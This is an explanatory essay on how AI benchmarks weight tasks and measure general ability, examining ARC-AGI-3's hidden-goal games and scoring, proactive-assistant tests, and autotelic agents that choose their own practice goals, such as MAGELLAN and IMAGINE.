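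Those ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the method treats the tasks as a sample from some relevant distribution. The ranges account for the chance of an unlucky sample, but not for the possibility that the sample came from the wrong distribution. METR acknowledges that the revision highlighted the importance of defining that distribution.

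The choice of tasks matters more for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough for them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In a later post, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

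### Reweighting published scores

Revising a task set changes many things at once, so it is easier to isolate the effect of weights by averaging fixed scores in different ways. As of March 2026, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for five models in each of five fields on its page *Economically Valuable Fields on XpertBench*. The table adds two possible totals. One weights all five fields equally, and the other counts only law and finance, as a bank's legal department might want.

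| | Law | Finance | Education | Research | Humanities | Equal weights | Law and finance, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 54.7 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 34.9 | 68.2 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| Seed1.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 60.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 27.5 | 54.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3 | 30.3 | 47.9 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 38.8 |

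GPT-5 comes first either way, but Gemini 3 Pro and Seed1.8 swap second and third place. In the bank's ranking, Seed1.8 also comes within a point of GPT-5, up from seven points behind. The swap doesn't require an extreme weighting. With equal weights, law and finance together make up 40% of the total. Seed1.8 passes Gemini 3 Pro if that share rises to just over 49%, with the weight still even within each group of fields.

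The top place is much harder to change. GPT-5 leads in every field except law, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 is four points ahead. If the other four fields shared the remaining weight equally, law would have to count for almost 81% of the total before Claude came first, a weighting that would suit few users other than law firms.

Sometimes the weight given to each field doesn't affect the ranking. On the harder questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning from the data company Scale AI, the top three models were GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3, in that order, in both finance and law, so no mix of the two fields would reorder them. But rankings within a single field can also depend on how its parts are weighted. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, found that the ranking on its own legal benchmark changed substantially from one area of law to another, and no model led in all of them.

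Some evaluators now publish several weightings. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* combines largely the same tests in different proportions for different professions. Its test of office workflows counts for 5% of the legal index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. The firm bases the weights on how often each ability comes up in a profession's work, which can differ from how much the ability matters. In the healthcare index, medical knowledge counts for 25% and avoiding made-up answers for 10%, although one invented drug dose could do more harm than many gaps in knowledge.

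The general index has changed its weights too. In version 4.3, agents and general ability each counted for 30%, and coding and science for 20% each, according to an announcement reposted by the newsletter The Code. The firm's stated reasons for its recent changes included making the index harder to game and keeping models from reaching the top of the scale. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with how much anyone values the work.

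Version 5.0 replaced the agents category with knowledge work and weighted all four categories equally. In a snapshot by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for a total of 26.0. Applying the old weights to the new categories would give the same model about 28.

A test's influence also depends on how its scores are scaled, not only on its published weight. Business projects make up 15% of the index, and Artificial Analysis converts a model's rating on them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points, to a model's index score. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

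### What the tasks stand for

Even well-chosen weights don't help if the tasks measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of reasoning that a model can pass by remembering the answers has low construct validity, however carefully its designers score it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to a summary in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The benchmarks without evidence of validity, almost half, may still be valid, but readers have to trust the designers that the tasks measure what is named in the title.

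*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which by the paper's measure make up only 7.6% of the US labour market. This is unsurprising, because programming tasks are easy to run and grade automatically. A high average over today's agent benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about programming ability.

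Two 2021 papers raised problems with choosing benchmark tasks, well before AI agents became common. *The Benchmark Lottery*, by Dehghani and colleagues, showed that picking different tasks from popular benchmarks could significantly change which method looked best. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite collection of tasks could stand for general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world.

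### Value choices in the idea of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of abilities. Many researchers treat it as the field's main goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that this focus on AGI makes it harder to set good goals and worsens six traps, which they describe.

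One trap the paper describes is presuming that a goal is neutral when it depends on values. To say that a system has reached human level, someone has to decide which human abilities count and how good a person to compare it with. Another trap, called "generality debt", is using the word "general" to put off decisions about what a system should be able to do. Two people can then agree that AGI is the goal while one hopes for a scientist and the other for a cheap office assistant. The paper recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and that more people have a say in choosing them.

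GDPval has a more specific goal. It ranks occupations by total wages, which favours work that employers pay a lot for and gives no weight to unpaid work such as looking after a relative. Readers might object to that choice, but they can easily find it in the benchmark's name and published method. Such choices are harder to see in an index named after intelligence, because the name suggests a property of the model, while the weights reflect decisions about what is worth testing.

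General targets may still be useful despite this argument. A researcher who wants to know whether one training method produces better models overall may reasonably prefer a broad average to a test of tax law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suggest a unifying goal, in case the field needs one, of "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as hard to turn into tasks and weights as AGI.

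### How much the correlations help

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly point out that many designers publish their rules for choosing tasks, and that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If scores are correlated, the exact mix of tasks should matter less.

Zhu examined twelve benchmarks from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, four of which test economically useful work. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Similarly, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,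 describes two earlier studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose two evaluators each build an index from n benchmarks, with no benchmark in common. If all the scores are on the same scale and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r, then the correlation between the two indexes is

r / (r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.79 and n = 6, this is 0.79 / 0.825, or about 0.96. The two evaluators could choose entirely different benchmarks and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Nobody could make a poor model look like one of the best by choosing a particular six of these benchmarks.

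But people usually compare models with similar scores. If scores on each index have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of almost three points when predicting one index from the other. On 16 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were the top three models on the index from Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks*, within 0.9 points of each other. On GDPval-AA that month, their best listed versions came sixth, fourth and fourteenth, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The margins of error for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 overlapped with the leader's, but Gemini 4 Carbon was clearly behind.

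Part of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything. With that trend removed, the factor explained 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. The trend reflects real progress, but it is little help to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

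Zhu then tested whether one number was enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For the economic benchmarks, three numbers predicted scores slightly better than one, but one did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Some pairs of skills may be much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of short programming problems and one of difficult general knowledge, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

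A strong correlation also doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. METR's seven models kept their order when the tasks changed, but GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 more than tripled. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could rank first in every field but be able to complete day-long tasks in only some of them.

These correlations don't cover the kinds of work that designers leave out. GDPval, for example, normally gives a model all the context it needs, whereas employees often have to work out what their manager wants. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers tested no other model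 this way, so it is unknown whether the usual ranking would have held.

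## What do tests that withhold the goal measure?

Some tests leave out the goal altogether, whereas even GDPval's shortened instructions gave GPT-5 a task. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, released in March 2026. Players get no rules and no description of how to win. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), lists "goal-setting" as one of four abilities the games test, alongside exploration, modelling and planning. If the games do test goal-setting, they measure an ability that GDPval and the Intelligence Index miss.

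### How the games work

Chollet, who defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills, co-founded the Foundation and designed the benchmark. The first two ARC tests used static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver isn't told the rule but knows that the goal is to produce the transformed grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver also has to discover the goal.

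The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy and serves as a tutorial. Designers may rely only on ideas they expect everyone to have, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". The Foundation keeps the games' informal names secret because a name could reveal the goal.

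Suppose a level shows a small orange square, some walls and a purple outline in the far corner. The player presses a few keys and finds that the square moves. The player guesses that it belongs inside the outline and moves it there, but nothing happens. The player then notices a striped patch and moves the square across it, which turns the square purple. This time, when the square reaches the outline, the next level appears, which is the only confirmation that the player has understood the goal.

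Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first try. Software also played the games at random, for up to a million moves, to check that nobody could win by luck. The designers wanted a random player to complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but tolerated lucky wins on the tutorial levels. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of one public game. The finished benchmark has 135 games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The public games are easier than the others.

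### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* names two criteria: how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The paper's formula for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The designers square the ratio because otherwise a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

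On official runs, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, mainly to save money. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and the Foundation would stop the 100-action model after 50 actions, leaving it with a score of zero.

Later levels count for more of a game's score. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 67%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

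The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The formula gives 1.15², or 132%, but the text gives 115%. The ARC Prize changelog lists a "per-level score cap" of "1.15x human baseline", which fits either reading. The difference matters for systems that beat the baseline on some levels and trail it on others. Suppose a model is far ahead on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes 1.5 times the baseline on the last. With a maximum of 132%, the early levels fully make up for the last one and the model scores 100% on the game, but with a maximum of 115%, it scores 91%.

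Until April the maximum was 100%, and the baseline was the second-best human tester on each level. The baseline is now roughly the median of those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rules one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, and a single weak level could keep people below 100% even if they were well ahead on most levels. These are good reasons, but both changes can only raise the score for the same play.

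The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Does ARC-AGI-3 test goal-setting?

The Foundation's instructions to every model begin: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers decide what counts as winning before any model plays, so the model's main task is to infer the goal. In the example with the orange square, the player had to discover where the square should go and could not choose the destination.

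The paper describes goal-setting more ambitiously, as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" partly from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The scoring doesn't reward this. A model that took an interest in the striped patch and skilfully used it to paint the screen in a symmetrical pattern would score zero. A prize announcement by ARC Prize refers to the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) had previewed the benchmark as requiring "goal acquisition", which is closer to what it tests.

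The human testing also leaves players little choice of goal. If ten people each had a different but sensible idea of what to do in a game, few would finish it, and the Foundation would send it back to its developer. In the remaining games, at least some people independently arrive at the designer's goal. This filter is necessary for a fair test of goal inference, but it excludes situations in which several goals are defensible, where choosing a goal matters most.

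The Foundation's claim still has some merit. Nobody gives the player a list of possible goals, so the player has to come up with candidates, which resembles goal generation. The player also has to choose subgoals, such as investigating the striped patch before heading for the outline. Every exploratory move lowers the score, but the benchmark credits these choices only through the levels they help to complete.

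As with Legg and Hutter's measure, a low score may mean that a model never found the goal or that it found the goal but planned badly. Reading the logs helps tell the two apart. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote out a strategy for each public game and went through the models' recorded reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A more direct check would be to tell some models the winning condition and see how much their scores improve.

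The Foundation also withholds a second goal, which is to use few actions. According to OpenAI, models aren't told how the benchmark scores them, so they don't know that extra actions count against them. A careful model might try every key and touch every object before heading for the exit. It would be following its instructions, but if it took twice as many actions as the baseline, it would lose three-quarters of the marks. So the score partly reflects a model's propensity to save actions without being asked.

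### From 0.5% to 100%

When the benchmark came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported the first perfect score. The December figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
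|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. A language model plays a game through software called a harness, which shows it the screen, passes on its moves and decides which earlier messages it sees again. In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and found two problems with the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 screens.

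This is a particular handicap when the goal is hidden, because the player has to find it by ruling out wrong guesses. If a player takes the orange square to the outline, sees nothing happen and then forgets why they went there, they may well try it again. Written notes help only if the player records the right details, often before knowing which ones will matter.

OpenAI changed both settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old messages before they disappeared. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Foundation now reports results from its standard harness and from a "provider adapter", which keeps a model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

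ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it reached 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off. Extra thinking seems to make up for some of what the model forgets, and a model with a good memory hardly needs it. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

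Constantin rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the article's title overstates the harness's effect, because the newer model also made a large difference. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games.

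The Foundation had a good reason to start with a plain setup. Developers can build much of their own insight into a harness, and the score then reflects their intelligence as well as the model's. For example, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game outside those three but left it at 0% on another. The provider adapter is less open to this objection because it handles memory in general and contains no advice about the games, so its score is probably the better estimate of what Astra can do when it tries. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, although those conditions may suit some models better than others.

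Other entrants have also made progress by improving memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for research papers in this year's ARC competition. They give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search that record with code.

Leading models can now work out the hidden goal of a small game at least as efficiently as most people who finish it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Models' scores below 1% in March were partly due to the harness, and they no longer support the conclusion that models can't find this kind of goal for themselves. But the scores don't show what a model would do in a game with nothing to win, since ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics and goals as "closed-ended".

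### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate "open-ended innovation". According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. The organisers call the current shortfall the "invention gap".

Whether ARC-AGI-4 would test the choice of goals depends on what its tasks leave open. An engineer who invents a new kind of pump to drain a client's mine has found a new means to someone else's goal. Another engineer might notice that the mine's warm water could heat the nearby village, a goal nobody had set. If ARC-AGI-4 states each problem and scores the solutions, it will test only the first kind of invention. To test the second, its scoring would have to give credit for worthwhile goals that the designers had not thought of.

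The Foundation's own examples show how easily the two are confused. According to Faisal, the organisers say that OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including goal acquisition. But they also say these proofs show what AI can do with open problems once someone has formalised them. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to work out what to prove.

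### Exploring before the question arrives

A test can also withhold the goal while the system explores and reveal it afterwards. Warrier and colleagues (2025) proposed one such test, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. An agent first interacts with an environment without receiving any reward. It is then scored on a task in a different but related environment. The agent doesn't know the task in advance, so it has to decide what is worth finding out.

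AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. The agent explores a world before it learns the task, which may be to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan a way to reach a given state, or predict how the environment's workings have changed. An agent that spent all its time exploring one part of the world would do badly.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three leading models of the time, and the people did better. Giving the models more computing power helped in some environments and made no difference in others. These results are from 2025, before the large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so they are a poor guide to how today's models would do.

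AutumnBench gives an agent more freedom than ARC-AGI-3 does to choose what to explore. During the first phase, no state of the world counts as a win, and two agents can prepare equally well by investigating different things. But the designers still write the later questions and so decide which facts about the environment will matter. By giving each environment three tasks, they also set how much each goal counts. An agent that knew about the three kinds of task could explore just to prepare for them, as if for a known exam. In the second phase, the planning tasks state the target. AutumnBench therefore tests how well an agent chooses what to learn, judged by how useful that knowledge is for goals the designers pick later.

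### Finding a problem that nobody mentioned

Tests of proactive assistants, which look for things that need doing without waiting for a request, come closer to everyday work. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, called PROBE. The assistant has to search a person's information for an issue that nobody has pointed out, identify the specific bottleneck in the person's work and carry out a suitable solution. For instance, a contract might need a signature by Friday from a manager whose calendar shows they leave on Wednesday.

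The best models in that study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 40% of the time from start to finish. An assistant has to get all three steps right, so it can get a score like this while doing fairly well on each one. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a 74% success rate on each would give about 40% overall.

PROBE tests whether an assistant notices a bottleneck that the test's designers planted, and the designers already know the right response. It can look like a test of goal generation because the user never asks for anything. In the garden, this would be like breaking the gutter on purpose and watching whether the gardener notices. A gardener who missed the gutter but found a wasps' nest by the back door would get no credit, even though finding the nest might have helped the family more. Planting the problem makes scoring reliable, and noticing it is a useful skill,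 but the test can't reward an assistant for finding a problem that the designers overlooked.

Another way to score proactive help is to ask people whether they want it. In *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu and colleagues recorded people's activities on their computers, had a model suggest tasks it could take on, and asked human annotators to accept or reject each suggestion. They then trained a second model to imitate those judgements and grade other assistants automatically. Because the annotators decide what counts as correct only after seeing a suggestion, an assistant can get credit for an idea that nobody had beforehand. But people may reject a good suggestion because its value isn't obvious yet, and a grader trained on their judgements will tend to repeat the mistake.

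## How do agents that set their own goals choose them, and how are they judged?

Most tests that withhold the goal still have one that someone fixed in advance. Researchers in developmental robotics, which models how children learn, build agents that train with no assigned goal. Colas and colleagues surveyed these agents, which are called autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end"). Such an agent has to choose what to practise, and its designers need a way to judge whether it chose well.

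### How an autotelic agent works

A robot arm that sets its own goals might work at a table with a block on it. The robot detects where the block is and draws a goal from its goal space, the set of goals it can represent. The goal might be to move the block to a particular square on the table. The robot tries, and its own reward function checks the result, perhaps giving 1 if the block is within a centimetre of the square and 0 otherwise. The robot then updates its policy and starts again with another goal. More advanced agents also update the goal space, the reward function and the rule for choosing goals.

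The robot can also learn from failed attempts. If the block ends up on the wrong square, the robot can treat the attempt as a success at moving the block to that square. Researchers call this hindsight learning. It works because the robot can score itself on any goal in its space, including goals it wasn't pursuing.

Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic, even if engineers wrote its goal space and reward function. Whether an agent qualifies also depends on what a researcher counts as part of it. AGENT57, a reinforcement learning program, has a mechanism that chooses how to balance outside rewards against a bonus for exploring. Its developers never described this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that AGENT57 is autotelic if the mechanism counts as part of the agent.

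### Choosing what to practise

Suppose the robot has five goals and a record of how often it succeeded at each, earlier in training and recently. The table shows how three selection rules would divide its practice time.

| | Earlier success | Recent success | Random choice | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.10 | 0.12 | 20% | 16% | 9% |
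| Push a block onto a target | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 37% | 91% |
| Touch a block | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Lift a block that is glued down | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 39% | 0% |

Choosing goals at random is simple but wastes time on goals the robot has mastered or can never reach. A novelty rule favours goals the robot has rarely tried or reached. This spreads its practice widely but can lead it to pursue rare events it cannot control.

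An intermediate-difficulty rule favours goals the robot achieves about half the time. The table uses the score 4r(1 − r), where r is the recent success rate. The score is 1 when r is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the robot always succeeds or always fails. The rule rightly gives the glued block no practice, but it gives the coin the most, even though the robot will never improve at it.

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success at a goal. It is 0.02 for stacking, 0.20 for pushing and 0 for touching. A robot that samples goals in proportion to progress therefore spends about 9% of its time on stacking (0.02/0.22) and about 91% on pushing. The mastered goal, the impossible goal and the coin get no time because the robot's success at them isn't changing.

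The same reasoning applies to agents that try to predict the world rather than control it. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits earlier work with the insight that improvement is a better reward than current performance, because an agent that seeks out large errors gets stuck wherever the world is unpredictable.

In practice a robot has to estimate its success rates from a limited number of attempts, so it can mistake luck for progress and go back to tossing the coin. If it compares its last 50 tosses with the 50 before, luck alone will make the two rates differ by about 0.08 on average, which is four times the real progress on stacking. If the other estimates were exact, the robot would spend about 27% of its practice time on the coin.

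A rule that counts only improvement misses forgetting, such as when the robot's success at touching drops from 0.95 to 0.80 while it learns to push. Many systems therefore use absolute learning progress, which treats a fall of 0.15 like a rise of 0.15. Touching would get 41% of the practice in this example. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) found that this rule sends an agent back to goals it is forgetting. But the rule doesn't account for whether practice will help. If success fell because the gripper broke, the robot would spend time on a skill it can't recover. A robot with too little memory for both skills could also keep relearning one while forgetting the other, with high "progress" throughout and no overall gain.

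One variant in the survey multiplies absolute progress by the failure rate, which favours goals the agent is still bad at. In the forgetting example, this would cut touching from 41% to 24%. *Subjective functions* proposes a rule that counts only positive surprises, so the agent always pursues goals it expects to go better than predicted.

All these rules use past progress to estimate future progress. If the robot can't stack blocks until it has learned to grip them, it makes no progress on stacking before then, so the rules can't distinguish stacking from lifting the glued block. Agents usually spend part of their time on randomly chosen goals so that they can detect when progress on a goal becomes possible.

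### Who supplies the goals

Engineers write the goal space for most of these agents. A robot that moves blocks might choose among all positions on the table, with success measured by distance from the chosen position, but it could never decide to sort the blocks by colour. Some agents instead learn a goal space from what they have already seen, for example by training a network to generate images of possible scenes. According to the survey, this still limits them to goals within the range of their past experience.

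Language can extend an agent's goals beyond that range. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent called IMAGINE that learns alongside a "social partner", a program that acts as a parent. After each attempt, the partner describes what the agent has achieved, in phrases such as "grasp red lion". The agent stores these phrases as possible goals and trains its own reward function to recognise when a phrase is true.

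IMAGINE then looks for words that can replace each other. If its partner has mentioned both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner may never have mentioned. Once it has some imagined goals, it picks from them half the time. Some imagined goals are impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

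This is a modest form of goal generation, because the partner chooses which outcomes to describe and sets out the objects the agent needs for its chosen goal. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) says that IMAGINE comes up with creative goals its tutor hadn't mentioned, but that it learns only simplified sentences built from patterns.

Large language models gave these agents a much wider range of goals. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model generates the goals and checks whether the agent has reached them. The agent, LMA3, learned many different skills in a text-based cooking game without predefined goals or reward functions. The researchers relied on the language model to keep the goals relevant to humans, because it had learned from human text what people find sensible and interesting.

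Goals that people find sensible in general may not suit a particular principal. For example, a robot could invent good cup-stacking exercises for itself when its owner wants help with laundry. *From Language to Drives* (2026) calls the problem of aligning human intentions with this kind of open-ended learning "largely unresolved".

### Predicting progress with MAGELLAN

Measuring learning progress takes many attempts when the goal space is large. With 25,000 goals, testing each goal once for every 1,000 training attempts would take 25 times as many attempts as the training. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a language model to predict its own success.

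The predictor takes a goal and a scene description and estimates the chance that the agent will succeed. The system trains it on the agent's most recent attempts and keeps older copies. It estimates learning progress as the absolute difference between the current predictor's estimate and an older copy's. Because the predictor learns which goals are similar, success at growing a tomato can raise the estimate for growing a carrot, even if the agent has never tried to grow one. The agent picks some goals at random and samples the rest in proportion to estimated progress. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

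The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which the agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions. The agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a baby herbivore, then feed the grown herbivore to a lion cub. Most combinations of goal and scene are impossible, often for reasons that aren't obvious, such as the lack of a bucket of water needed two steps earlier. In the 25,000-goal version, 80% of the goals are impossible, 16% involve grasping something, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore.

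Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model with 248 million parameters for 500,000 attempts and repeated each experiment eight times. Among the methods without expert help, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in all four feasible categories. When goals were chosen at random, the model spent most of its time on impossible ones. With a simpler method that tracked progress separately for each goal, the model never mastered the goals involving carnivores. Another method did better than MAGELLAN, but its designers had told it each goal's category and had grouped all the impossible goals together.

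MAGELLAN's predictions were also fairly accurate on new goals. The average error was 0.01 for grasping, 0.05 for plants, 0.08 for herbivores and 0.30 for carnivores. Overall it was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method that used expert categories. When the researchers replaced every goal in the middle of training, MAGELLAN adapted quickly if the agent had been making progress on similar goals. If progress had stopped everywhere, the expert categories led the agent to new opportunities sooner.

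These are good results for a small model in a toy world, but Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to real-world settings. MAGELLAN selects goals but does not generate them, since the researchers generated all 25,000.

### Practising before the task arrives

Two systems from 2026 choose their own goals to prepare for later tasks. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot 50 rounds of play. In each round, a language model suggests several tasks, and the system picks the one with the highest score. The score is the task's novelty multiplied by its difficulty, 4r(1 − r), where r is here the average success rate of the skills the task needs. The system then writes code to control the robot and saves any successful code as a reusable skill.

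A pairing of object and skill that the robot has never tried has a novelty of 1, and one that it has tried three times has a novelty of 0.5. A new task using skills that succeed 90% of the time scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. A task that the robot has tried three times, using skills that succeed half the time, scores higher, at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The researchers then tested the robot on tasks it hadn't practised. They compared this "curious" play with no play and with 50 rounds of randomly chosen tasks.

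| | No play | Random play | Curious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic robot agent | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

The headline gain of 20.6 percentage points is the difference between the basic agent without play and the full system with play, so better software for carrying out tasks accounts for much of it. Curious play adds eight or nine points and random play only about two, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the amount of practice.

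The other system, ULEE, learns in small grid worlds. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained a second agent to search each world for goals that the main agent finds hard. The main agent then practises the goals it is expected to fail between 10% and 90% of the time. ULEE measures difficulty after the main agent has had several tries at a goal, because the later tests also allow time to adapt. After this training, the agent reached more than twice as many new goals in 20 tries as an agent that acted at random. But on two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

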